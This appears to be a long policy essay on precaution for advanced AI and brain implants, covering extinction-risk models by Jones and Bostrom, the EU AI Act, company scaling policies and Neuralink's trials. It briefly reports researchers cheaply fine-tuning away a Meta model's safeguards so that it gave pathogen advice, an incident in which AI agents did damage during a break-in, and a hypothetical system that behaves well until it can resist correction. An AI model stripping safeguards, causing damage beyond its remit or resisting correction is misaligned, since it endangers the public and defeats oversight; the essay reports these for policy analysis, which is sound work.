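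This seems to contradict the European Environment Agency, which thinks officials hesitate to restrict things because the losses from acting are easier to see. Both can be right. When officials ban a product that is already on sale, such as asbestos, its makers and their workers know exactly what they are losing, but most of the people who would have gained from a blocked new product don't know they would have benefited. We should therefore expect governments to be too slow to remove old hazards and too quick to block new products. Advanced AI falls between the two, because it already has wealthy makers and many users, while the people whom a future medical AI might cure have no lobby.

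### Jones's model of growth and extinction

More and Thierer say that lost benefits are large but don't measure them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to measure them in a simplified model. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how great a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones says the danger figures are "completely made up", since his aim is to find out what the answer depends on. To compare the gain with the danger, he expresses the value of life in terms of consumption. Standard estimates put a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of everyone dying is therefore equivalent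 to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained, so society should use the AI. If the danger is 2% a year, the equivalent loss is 12% and society should never start using it.

As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the danger is 1% a year, the society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3.

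| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answer falls so sharply because, when γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, a year of life scores 6 at today's consumption and can never score more than 7, however much consumption grows.

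In Jones's second model, the society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. He also assumes the AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
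| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven if the alternative were to stay at 6 for ever, but ordinary growth would bring much of the improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk. If γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, and says that fits with economists' usual preference for values of γ above 1.

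Longer lives change the result because the ceiling on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to them. As Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction, since both concern the chance of being alive. So unless γ is close to 1, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances. A government persuaded by the model should ask whether less dangerous systems could provide most of the cures.

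Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI doesn't affect death rates, because more future is at stake. If the AI halves death rates, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations live longer too. The 91% figure depends heavily on the discount rate Jones chose, which makes a future with fewer deaths almost infinitely valuable. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

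Jones mentions two omissions that matter for precaution. His models treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. They also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), and in August 2025 he reported an error in his code. With the error fixed, pausing was the best choice in some of his cases.

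### Bostrom's model of timing

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped make the danger from AI widely known. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now argues that people alive today might gain from taking a very large risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill him, but who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

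His simplest model counts years of life. People now have about 40 years left on average. They would have about 1,400 if superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

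A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying in the meantime. These are some of the delays that give people the most expected years:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
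| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the danger starts high and falls slowly but steadily. Even then, people would launch while the risk was still large. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, it would still be about 19% after 9.4 years.

The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are at least as sensitive to assumptions as Jones's. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens it to 29 years. Adding the assumption that life after superintelligence is twice as good brings it back to zero, and adding the assumption that extra years of life gradually lose value raises it to 4.4 years.

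Bostrom's death rate is also too high, which overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant rate, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, the deaths during that year cancel almost all of this gain. At the actual death rate, they would cancel less than a third of it, and the best delay would be several years instead of 8 months.

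Bostrom's suggestion is more cautious than the 97% figure implies. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

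People would choose different launch dates. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent can be rational for humanity as a whole, and worries that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage somebody to launch sooner.

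Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly object that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which gives no weight to the loss of every future generation. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, and is working out what one part of a more complex morality implies. In 2003 he had concluded that if future generations count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

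Other readers pointed out that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, could be worse than death. They also asked how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, perhaps 50 years, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

### When the first failure is the last

The main objection to the presumption is that nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Thierer's argument about learning curves draws on technologies such as aviation, in which each accident kills a limited number of people and the manufacturer can then find the fault and repair its other planes. Fuller's compensation would also fail, because nobody would be left to receive it. Small chances of extinction also add up over successive generations of AI, however much people learn from earlier generations.

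People who hold this view can reply that weaker systems will fail in smaller ways before any system fails fatally, and that a society that stops building them loses the chance to learn what to fix. Bostrom similarly warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards in a world with no experience of weaker systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for this reply. OpenAI's agents did real damage but nobody died, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

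The reply holds only if small failures resemble large ones. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction would give little warning, and fixing the faults of weaker systems might not prepare anyone for it.

Thierer argues instead that sweeping restrictions could themselves create existential risks by depriving people of technologies that would protect them from other dangers. As with the pandemic that only AI could stop, the choice then depends on which danger is more likely, and a presumption for either side doesn't settle that. The presumption for innovation is easier to defend for a tutoring program or a system that reads X-rays, because they can be withdrawn when they fail, and most of the people they harm can be compensated.

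## Regulation in proportion to the risk

A program that reads X-rays doesn't need the same law as a system that might escape its developer's control. People who take a middle view between precaution and a presumption for innovation want governments to match each measure to how severe the harm could be, how strong the evidence is and whether anyone could undo the damage. They also want every measure to be provisional, so that officials can tighten or relax it as researchers learn more.

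### The European Commission's six criteria

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned this view into guidance for officials, partly to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for keeping out foreign goods. Officials may invoke the principle only if they have identified a possible harmful effect and scientists, after evaluating it as fully as they can, still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They should consider a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Politicians then decide how much risk to accept, and may respond by doing nothing, funding research or warning the public.

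The Commission lists six criteria for stronger measures. Suppose officials have a few reports that a medical chatbot tells people with chest pain not to worry, and nobody knows how often this happens.

1. The measure should be proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen. It shouldn't aim at zero risk, and officials should consider less restrictive alternatives, such as making the chatbot send anyone with chest pain to a doctor. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
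2. It shouldn't discriminate, so a foreign chatbot that works the same way gets the same rule as a domestic one.
3. It should be consistent with measures in similar fields where the evidence is complete. If officials allow telephone advice lines with a known error rate, they should be about as strict with the chatbot.
4. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. Some of the chatbot's users would otherwise have asked nobody. The comparison isn't purely economic, and the Commission gives public health more weight than money.
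5. They should review the measure as the science develops. They keep it while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high, and then change or lift it.
6. The measure may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Officials could make the developer pay for a study of the chatbot's answers.

Under the fifth criterion, measures are provisional because knowledge will develop, but they need not end on a fixed date. The Commission follows a WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets countries act on insufficient evidence but requires them to look for more. Without that requirement, a restriction could last forever because nobody funded the study that might end it. The Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities don't excuse long delays.

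The sixth criterion is much weaker than the Wingspread statement. European law already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until their makers show otherwise. But the Commission refuses to make that a general rule and wants officials to decide case by case whether the producer should bear the burden of proof.

The political scientist Majone (2002) calls the precautionary approach deeply ambiguous and says it lacks clear definitions and sound logical foundations. His criticism partly applies to the first criterion, which requires officials to fit the measure to the chosen level of protection. Politicians choose that level, so a government that tolerated almost no risk could call nearly any ban proportional. The consistency criterion limits this a little, because the government would have to explain why it accepts mistakes from a telephone advice line but not from a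 chatbot.

### Paying to keep a choice open

A provisional restriction is most useful when people will soon know more and couldn't reverse a decision taken today. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until then. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) uses it to explain his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which people pay a premium to keep the status quo and stay flexible while they gather information. He finds that American environmental statutes that emphasise irreversible losses implicitly reflect this idea.

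Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, is close to irreversible because anyone can copy the file. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being harmful, and publishing it is worth +100 if it is safe and −300 if it is harmful. The company could instead keep the model on its own servers for a year of tests, which would settle the question at a loss of 15.

| | Model is safe | Model is harmful | Expected value |
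|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Test for a year, then decide | +85 | −15 | +65 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | +100 | −30 | +74 |

Without the loss of 15 from the delay, testing first would be worth 80, or 60 more than publishing now. The option is therefore worth 60, and the delay is worthwhile if it loses less than that. In the last row, the company could recall a harmful model after it had done only 30 of damage. Publishing at once would be the best choice in that case, even though the model is just as likely to be harmful.

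Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. The option is worth 30 if the tests would catch only half of harmful models, and nothing if they would catch none, in which case the company has wasted a year.

Almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, since lost time cannot be recovered. A precautionary principle that covered all such losses would apply to every decision, including the decision to wait. It is useful only if the people applying it consider both the size and the permanence of each loss, including losses caused by delay.

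### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that waits for information may also lose the chance to act on it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In 1905 a city could have restricted cars easily, but nobody knew how they would affect the air or the layout of towns. By the time people knew, restricting cars was much harder because millions of people had no other way to get to work.

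Early control is easy only for a government that has the means to exercise it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides those means into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Governments often lack all four when a technology is new. An AI company may be able to change a model in an afternoon, while the responsible ministry has no staff with the expertise to tell it what to change.

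Early control can also miss its target. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of the act obsolete almost at once.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to keep decisions decentralised and develop technologies in small, flexible steps, so that people could learn quickly and mistakes would be easy to correct. People sometimes treat the dilemma instead as an argument for strict precaution while a technology is young. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his work in any depth. By Collingridge's standard, a company does fairly well if it gives a new model to a few hundred users before releasing it to everyone. Dismissing a hospital's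 radiologists because a program reads the scans would be a bad decision, because the hospital couldn't easily reverse it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the largest attempt so far to match AI rules to risk. For most systems, the legal duties depend on the intended use.

| Kind of system | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Collecting faces from the internet indiscriminately for a recognition database | Don't sell or use it | February 2025 |
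| High-risk use | Choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight | December 2027 |
| High-risk product part | Safety components of lifts and toys | The same | August 2028 |
| Needs disclosure | Chatbots that talk to customers | Tell people they are talking to a machine | August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No special duties | – |

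The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates, according to the National Law Review. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write a program and explain chemistry, so its intended use is a poor guide to its risk. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

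Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety and security framework that explains how they manage these risks, and a report on how each model complies with it.

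The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

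Commentators who call the Act precautionary don't all mean the same thing. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell traces the Act's approach to the principle in the EU treaties and compares it with the testing of new drugs. Winter and Bullock point out that the Code of Practice invokes the EU's version of the precautionary principle, which weighs the costs of regulating against those of not regulating.

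The comparison with drugs goes too far, because nobody needs a licence to train a general-purpose model or release one in Europe, and makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Much of the Act is closer to prevention than to precaution, since it deals with known risks, such as discrimination by hiring programs. Its most precautionary part is the 10²⁵ threshold, which creates duties before anyone has found a danger in the particular model and leaves it to the developer to show that they aren't needed. Those duties are mainly to look for dangers and reduce them. The Act therefore mostly follows the weak version of the principle, found in the Rio Declaration, with a little of the strong version from the Wingspread Statement.

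The Act meets some of the Commission's old criteria better than others. It grades duties by risk and makes developers produce evidence, and the Commission can update the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold without a new law. The postponement of the high-risk duties fits less well, because nobody had found that hiring programs were safer than people thought. Officials defended the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late, and supporters also wanted to reduce the burden on European firms.

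A computing threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly. Winter and Bullock expect any rule based on computation alone to become obsolete fairly quickly, because developers keep building more capable models with less computation. Their example is California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that Tokson supported. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

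The AI Act's threshold is easier to update, but legislators fixed other parts of the Act in the statute. For example, the systemic-risk duties apply to models rather than to the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock note that this often makes it unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow, or only a new version of the old one.

### Company thresholds

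AI companies began writing graded rules for themselves before the Act applied to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy named dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone to make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards the company needed before going further with a model that had them. If it couldn't provide the safeguards, it would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks.

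This is very close to a graded precautionary principle. The capability is the harm condition, a test result is the evidence, and the safeguards are the remedy. A company can also act before the evidence is complete. In May 2025 Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risks when it released an agent that could use a computer on its own.

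The frameworks differ in when safeguards apply and in what happens when a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

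Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. This version relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

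A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may get the same dangerous system a few months later from people who take fewer precautions. A pause that achieves nothing isn't a proportional remedy. But the old pledge was valuable because it applied even when it was hard to keep. The new condition releases the company when competition is close, which is also when it is most tempted to skimp on safety. Every company in a close race could give the same reason, and then none would stop.

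A law that applies to all companies removes that excuse, at least within one market. But so far legislators have mostly required companies to have a policy and let them decide its content. Winter and Bullock note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in effect make developers publish documents similar to those they already wrote voluntarily. Such laws let the public see when a company weakens a promise, but don't by themselves oblige the company to keep it.

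### Preparing before restricting

In *Radical Optionality* (Institute for Law & AI, April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock try to escape Collingridge's dilemma. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to build the ability to regulate well. Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic and so is not a neutral judge, presents this in *Import AI 456* as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

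Winter and Bullock rest their case on four assumptions:

- AI may bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which policies would suit them.
- A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for it.

The fourth assumption matters most for timing. If it takes five years to hire experts, set up secure channels and learn how to test models, a government that starts when the danger is obvious will be five years late. Frightened officials may then regulate clumsily.

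Most of the essay's proposals are about information and people. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government office, and publish whatever isn't sensitive. The law would protect employees who warn that office about serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, support independent testers, set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, and reform how they hire. They could also keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and the essay argues even this is far too little.

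These measures place little burden on developers. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Audits would be somewhat more of a burden.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning against deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Winter and Bullock expect that the provision would have been very hard to reverse and that no federal law would have replaced the state laws soon, because Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A government that wants to keep its options open should be as wary of a permanent promise not to regulate as of a permanent ban on a technology.

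The proposal is radical because they think governments should accept almost any financial cost. In their view, a 5% chance of some improvement in how the transition goes would justify a measure "a thousand times over", even with a 95% chance that it would be wasted. But a 5% chance of a very slight improvement may be worth less than a vaccine programme. The same reasoning would also support every project that anybody could connect to AI, a problem Munthe warned about for existential risks in general.

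*Radical Optionality* also distances itself from precaution more than it needs to. It rejects the "hard" precautionary principle and prefers the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term. But it accepts that a version with cost-benefit analysis might be compatible with its approach. The European Commission goes further and includes funding research and informing the public among the possible applications of the principle, so much of the essay would count as moderate precaution by the Commission's standard.

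Libertarian critics can object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede the danger and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Because they also worry that a government could use control over AI to entrench itself or punish its enemies, they don't propose wider emergency powers. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can abuse such powers.

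Under that restraint, an agency might discover that a model is dangerous and still lack the authority to stop its release, and a Congress that passes 27 laws in a year may not grant that authority in time. The essay's best answer, which it mentions only briefly, is a conditional rule that takes effect when a stated trigger occurs. For example, a law passed now could keep any model that helps amateurs make a pathogen in a controlled trial off the market until its developer adds safeguards. Legislators would debate the trigger calmly and in advance, and a company couldn't revise it under pressure from a competitor.

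Readers of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) raised two further difficulties. One thought the harder problem was deciding when a government should use the powers it has built up. Another pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, and doubted that an agency whose members the president can dismiss at will could build up an expert staff.

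Bullock argues that people who want strict regulation should still prefer his approach to the status quo. He is probably right about the individual measures, since even a licensing agency would need test results and staff. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years could still worry that politicians will treat preparation as a substitute for action.

### Rules for uses or rules for the technology

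Howell objects to grading AI by risk, at least for language models. She argues that regulators developed their methods for an older kind of "big data" AI, and that language models come from a different computing paradigm. A program that scores loan applications has one job, so an auditor can list the ways it might fail and estimate how often each will happen. But people keep finding new uses for a language model, and no list made before release will cover them. AEI's report therefore recommends case-based rules for specific applications instead of one general framework.

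Howell is right that officials can learn little about a general-purpose model from a risk category assigned in advance. She also expected a separate liability directive to hold developers responsible for unexpected harm, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

Her remedy suits a chatbot that gives tax advice, because a regulator can write rules for tax advice and a customer who loses money can complain. The remedy doesn't suit the dangers that most worry supporters of precaution, since someone who wants to make a pathogen won't register that use. If nobody can predict how people will use these models, rules for known uses won't cover the unforeseen ones.

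*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development, as well as in its particular uses. The paper opens with an experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta language model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on training the original.

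A rule about how models are used would have come too late in that case, because once a developer has published a model, anyone can strip out its safeguards in private. Arbel and colleagues note that a leading model of the time was a file of about 140 gigabytes and took little more than an hour to download. The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to control a published model than of the risk of a pandemic, because, as the professors acknowledge, getting the instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

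They insist that their argument isn't hostile to technology and that AI's possible benefits deserve equal consideration. Since neither the benefits nor the harms can be known with certainty, they favour precaution through advance oversight, lawsuits and international agreements. As with the unstable estimates of extinction risk, uncertainty favours caution only where mistakenly restricting something is easier to reverse than mistakenly allowing it. This condition holds for publishing a model's weights, but much less for keeping a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can withdraw it or add a safeguard the same day.

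Regulating the technology also requires a legal definition of which models are dangerous enough to cover, which raises the problem of thresholds again. The AI Act regulates hiring programs and lifts by use, and the most capable systems by model. This is untidy, and companies complain about the overlap. But a biased hiring program does harm through one use, while a model that can teach virology does harm through whichever use its owner chooses, and neither Howell's approach nor a rule for models alone would deal well with both.

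## The case for precaution with brain-computer interfaces

A brain implant is in some ways easier to regulate than a general-purpose AI model, because a surgeon has to insert each one, nobody can download a copy, and a faulty one usually hurts only the person who has it. But people also fear that these devices could change how someone thinks, feels or decides, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure such changes. The user may not notice them, or may welcome them. Officials therefore have to decide which mental changes count as harm before they can apply the precautionary principle, a question that physical injuries don't raise.

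### Documented harms and conjectures

| Harm | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical injury | The patient | Infections often, brain damage often not | Documented |
| Loss of the maker's support | The user | Only if somebody else maintains the device | Documented for a few implants |
| Exposure of neural data | The user | No, once others have copies | Companies already collect the data; general mind-reading is conjecture |
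| Altered identity or agency | The user and close relatives | Often, by adjusting the device | Documented for some stimulators, mostly conjecture for implants that only record |
| A divide between enhanced and unenhanced people | Everyone | With difficulty | Conjecture |

The surgical risks are the best understood. Capital's *Cipuri implantate în creier*, a report on Elon Musk's implant company Neuralink, lists bleeding, infection, seizures and device failure. Bleeding in the brain can kill the patient or cause permanent disability.

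A company may also fail or stop supporting its implants while people still rely on them. Around 2020 the American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which left more than 350 people with no reliable source of repairs. An Australian woman with epilepsy had to give up a brain implant that warned her of seizures after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She had wanted to keep it, and later described it as part of herself. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, ask whether a manufacturer should keep any property rights in a device once it works as part of somebody's body. They think the old legal rule that nobody may own another person's body should apply, which would rule out some monthly subscription models.

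How much neural data can reveal about a person's mental state depends on the device. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues write in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces* that current systems can interpret basic states such as attention and fatigue. In 2011 researchers at Berkeley reconstructed rough images from the brain scans of people watching film trailers. In 2025 a team at Stanford decoded some words that paralysed volunteers with implants only imagined saying, and showed that a user could lock the decoder with an imagined password. These results don't show that a headset can read a stranger's secrets. But a company that stores recordings today could analyse them with better software in ten years, and users can't change their brains the way they would change a stolen password.

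Evidence of altered identity comes mainly from devices that stimulate the brain. Some people with Parkinson's disease have become impulsive or manic after receiving a deep brain stimulator, and doctors can often reverse these effects by adjusting the current. Jotterand and colleagues warn that stimulation may also change the brain's connections, with lasting effects on mood and personality. An implant that only records brain activity has fewer ways to alter identity, although its software could still misrepresent what a user meant to say.

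The divide between enhanced and unenhanced people remains hypothetical because no implant yet gives healthy people an ability worth an operation. Bublitz and colleagues concede that implants have no compelling uses for healthy people at present. They expect the pressure to get an implant to resemble the pressure to dope in sport, where athletes who would rather stay clean take drugs to keep up with rivals. The divide is the one harm in the table that would fall largely on people who never agreed to use a device.

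Most of these harms are serious for the person affected, but they are not catastrophes in the sense used for advanced AI, because other people can learn from them and stop using the device. A fault or cyberattack that hit millions of implants at once would come closer, but that could happen only if millions of people had implants that could stimulate their brains. The catastrophe version of the precautionary principle therefore gives little support to restrictions today.

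Gardiner's condition that people have little to gain fits some brain implants better than AI. A healthy person who can already type and speak loses very little by waiting for a safer implant. Someone who can do neither may lose a great deal, so the case for precaution depends heavily on who the device is for.

### Neuralink and the burden of proof

American law already requires makers of medical brain implants to provide evidence of safety. A company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant in people and separate approval to sell it. According to Popular Science's *Neuralink human brain-computer implant trials finally get FDA approval*, the agency rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials before granting permission in 2023.

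Testing then proceeds in stages, as it does for drugs. A first study typically involves five to ten people and lets the company adapt its design as problems appear. Later studies include more people. The last, called a pivotal trial, is meant to provide the main evidence for an application to sell the device.

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) recounts that some of its electrode threads retracted within weeks, leaving fewer usable electrodes. Neuralink disclosed the problem in May 2024, changed how its software processed the signals and reported that Arbaugh's performance had improved. Because the company was still in an early trial, one volunteer encountered a fault that might otherwise have affected many customers. But the public depended on the company to disclose it. Bublitz and colleagues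 complain that commercial developers often neither publish their research nor submit it to peer review.

By November 2026, more than 30 people in the United States, Canada and Britain had received Neuralink's implant. That is enough people to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of 30 participants suffered a particular injury, its true rate could still be nearly 10%, by the same 95% standard used earlier for AI tests. With 135 participants and no injuries, that upper limit would fall to about 2%. NeuWire Medical, which makes a nerve stimulator for stroke patients, plans to enrol up to 135 people in its pivotal trial and compare real stimulation with a sham treatment. Neuralink hasn't announced how many people its pivotal trial will include.

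On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved a brain implant trial called LINK. It is for American adults severely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. Researchers will study whether participants can operate digital devices by thought and whether this makes them more independent, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). They will also assess the implant's long-term safety and reliability. Participants need a dependable carer and should expect to take part for about 24 months.

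The approval doesn't allow Neuralink to sell the implant, and a successful trial wouldn't automatically do so either, according to Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026). The company would still have to apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the riskiest devices. unwire.hk cites a US government commission's estimate that the agency may take 12 to 18 months to review a new kind of brain implant.

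Neuralink's claim that LINK is the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States is true only if the term "brain-computer interface" excludes devices that treat the brain by stimulating it. The FDA approved deep brain stimulation for tremor in 1997. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, available in the United States since 2013, detects abnormal brain activity and responds with a pulse. Jotterand and colleagues count it as a brain-computer interface, and the FDA approved it only after a pivotal trial.

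The claim is more plausible for implants that turn brain activity into computer commands. Synchron, which threads its electrodes into a blood vessel in the brain, had permission for an early American trial in July 2021, as NNY360's *NYC brain computer startup announces FDA trial before Elon Musk* reported. Neuralink got permission almost two years later. Paradromics (2026) was still recruiting for an early feasibility study in October 2026. In the Netherlands, ABILITY Neurotech (2026) received approval in May for its first long-term implants. Neuralink seems to have overtaken its rivals, although it was not the first to test such a device in people.

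Clinical trials of brain-computer interfaces are much better at detecting an infection than a gradual change in someone's concentration or relationships. Bublitz and colleagues want researchers to interview users in depth and study their behaviour, because ordinary clinical trials may miss subtle effects. Even with these methods, a two-year trial can't show what an implant does over twenty years.

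### Consumer devices and neural data

A company that sells a headset to healthy people usually avoids this process. The headset's electrodes can measure brain activity for a game or a concentration exercise without surgery. Jotterand and colleagues say that companies selling neurotechnology for games, schools and workplaces often leave the burden of proof with the user, which reverses the rule in the Wingspread statement.

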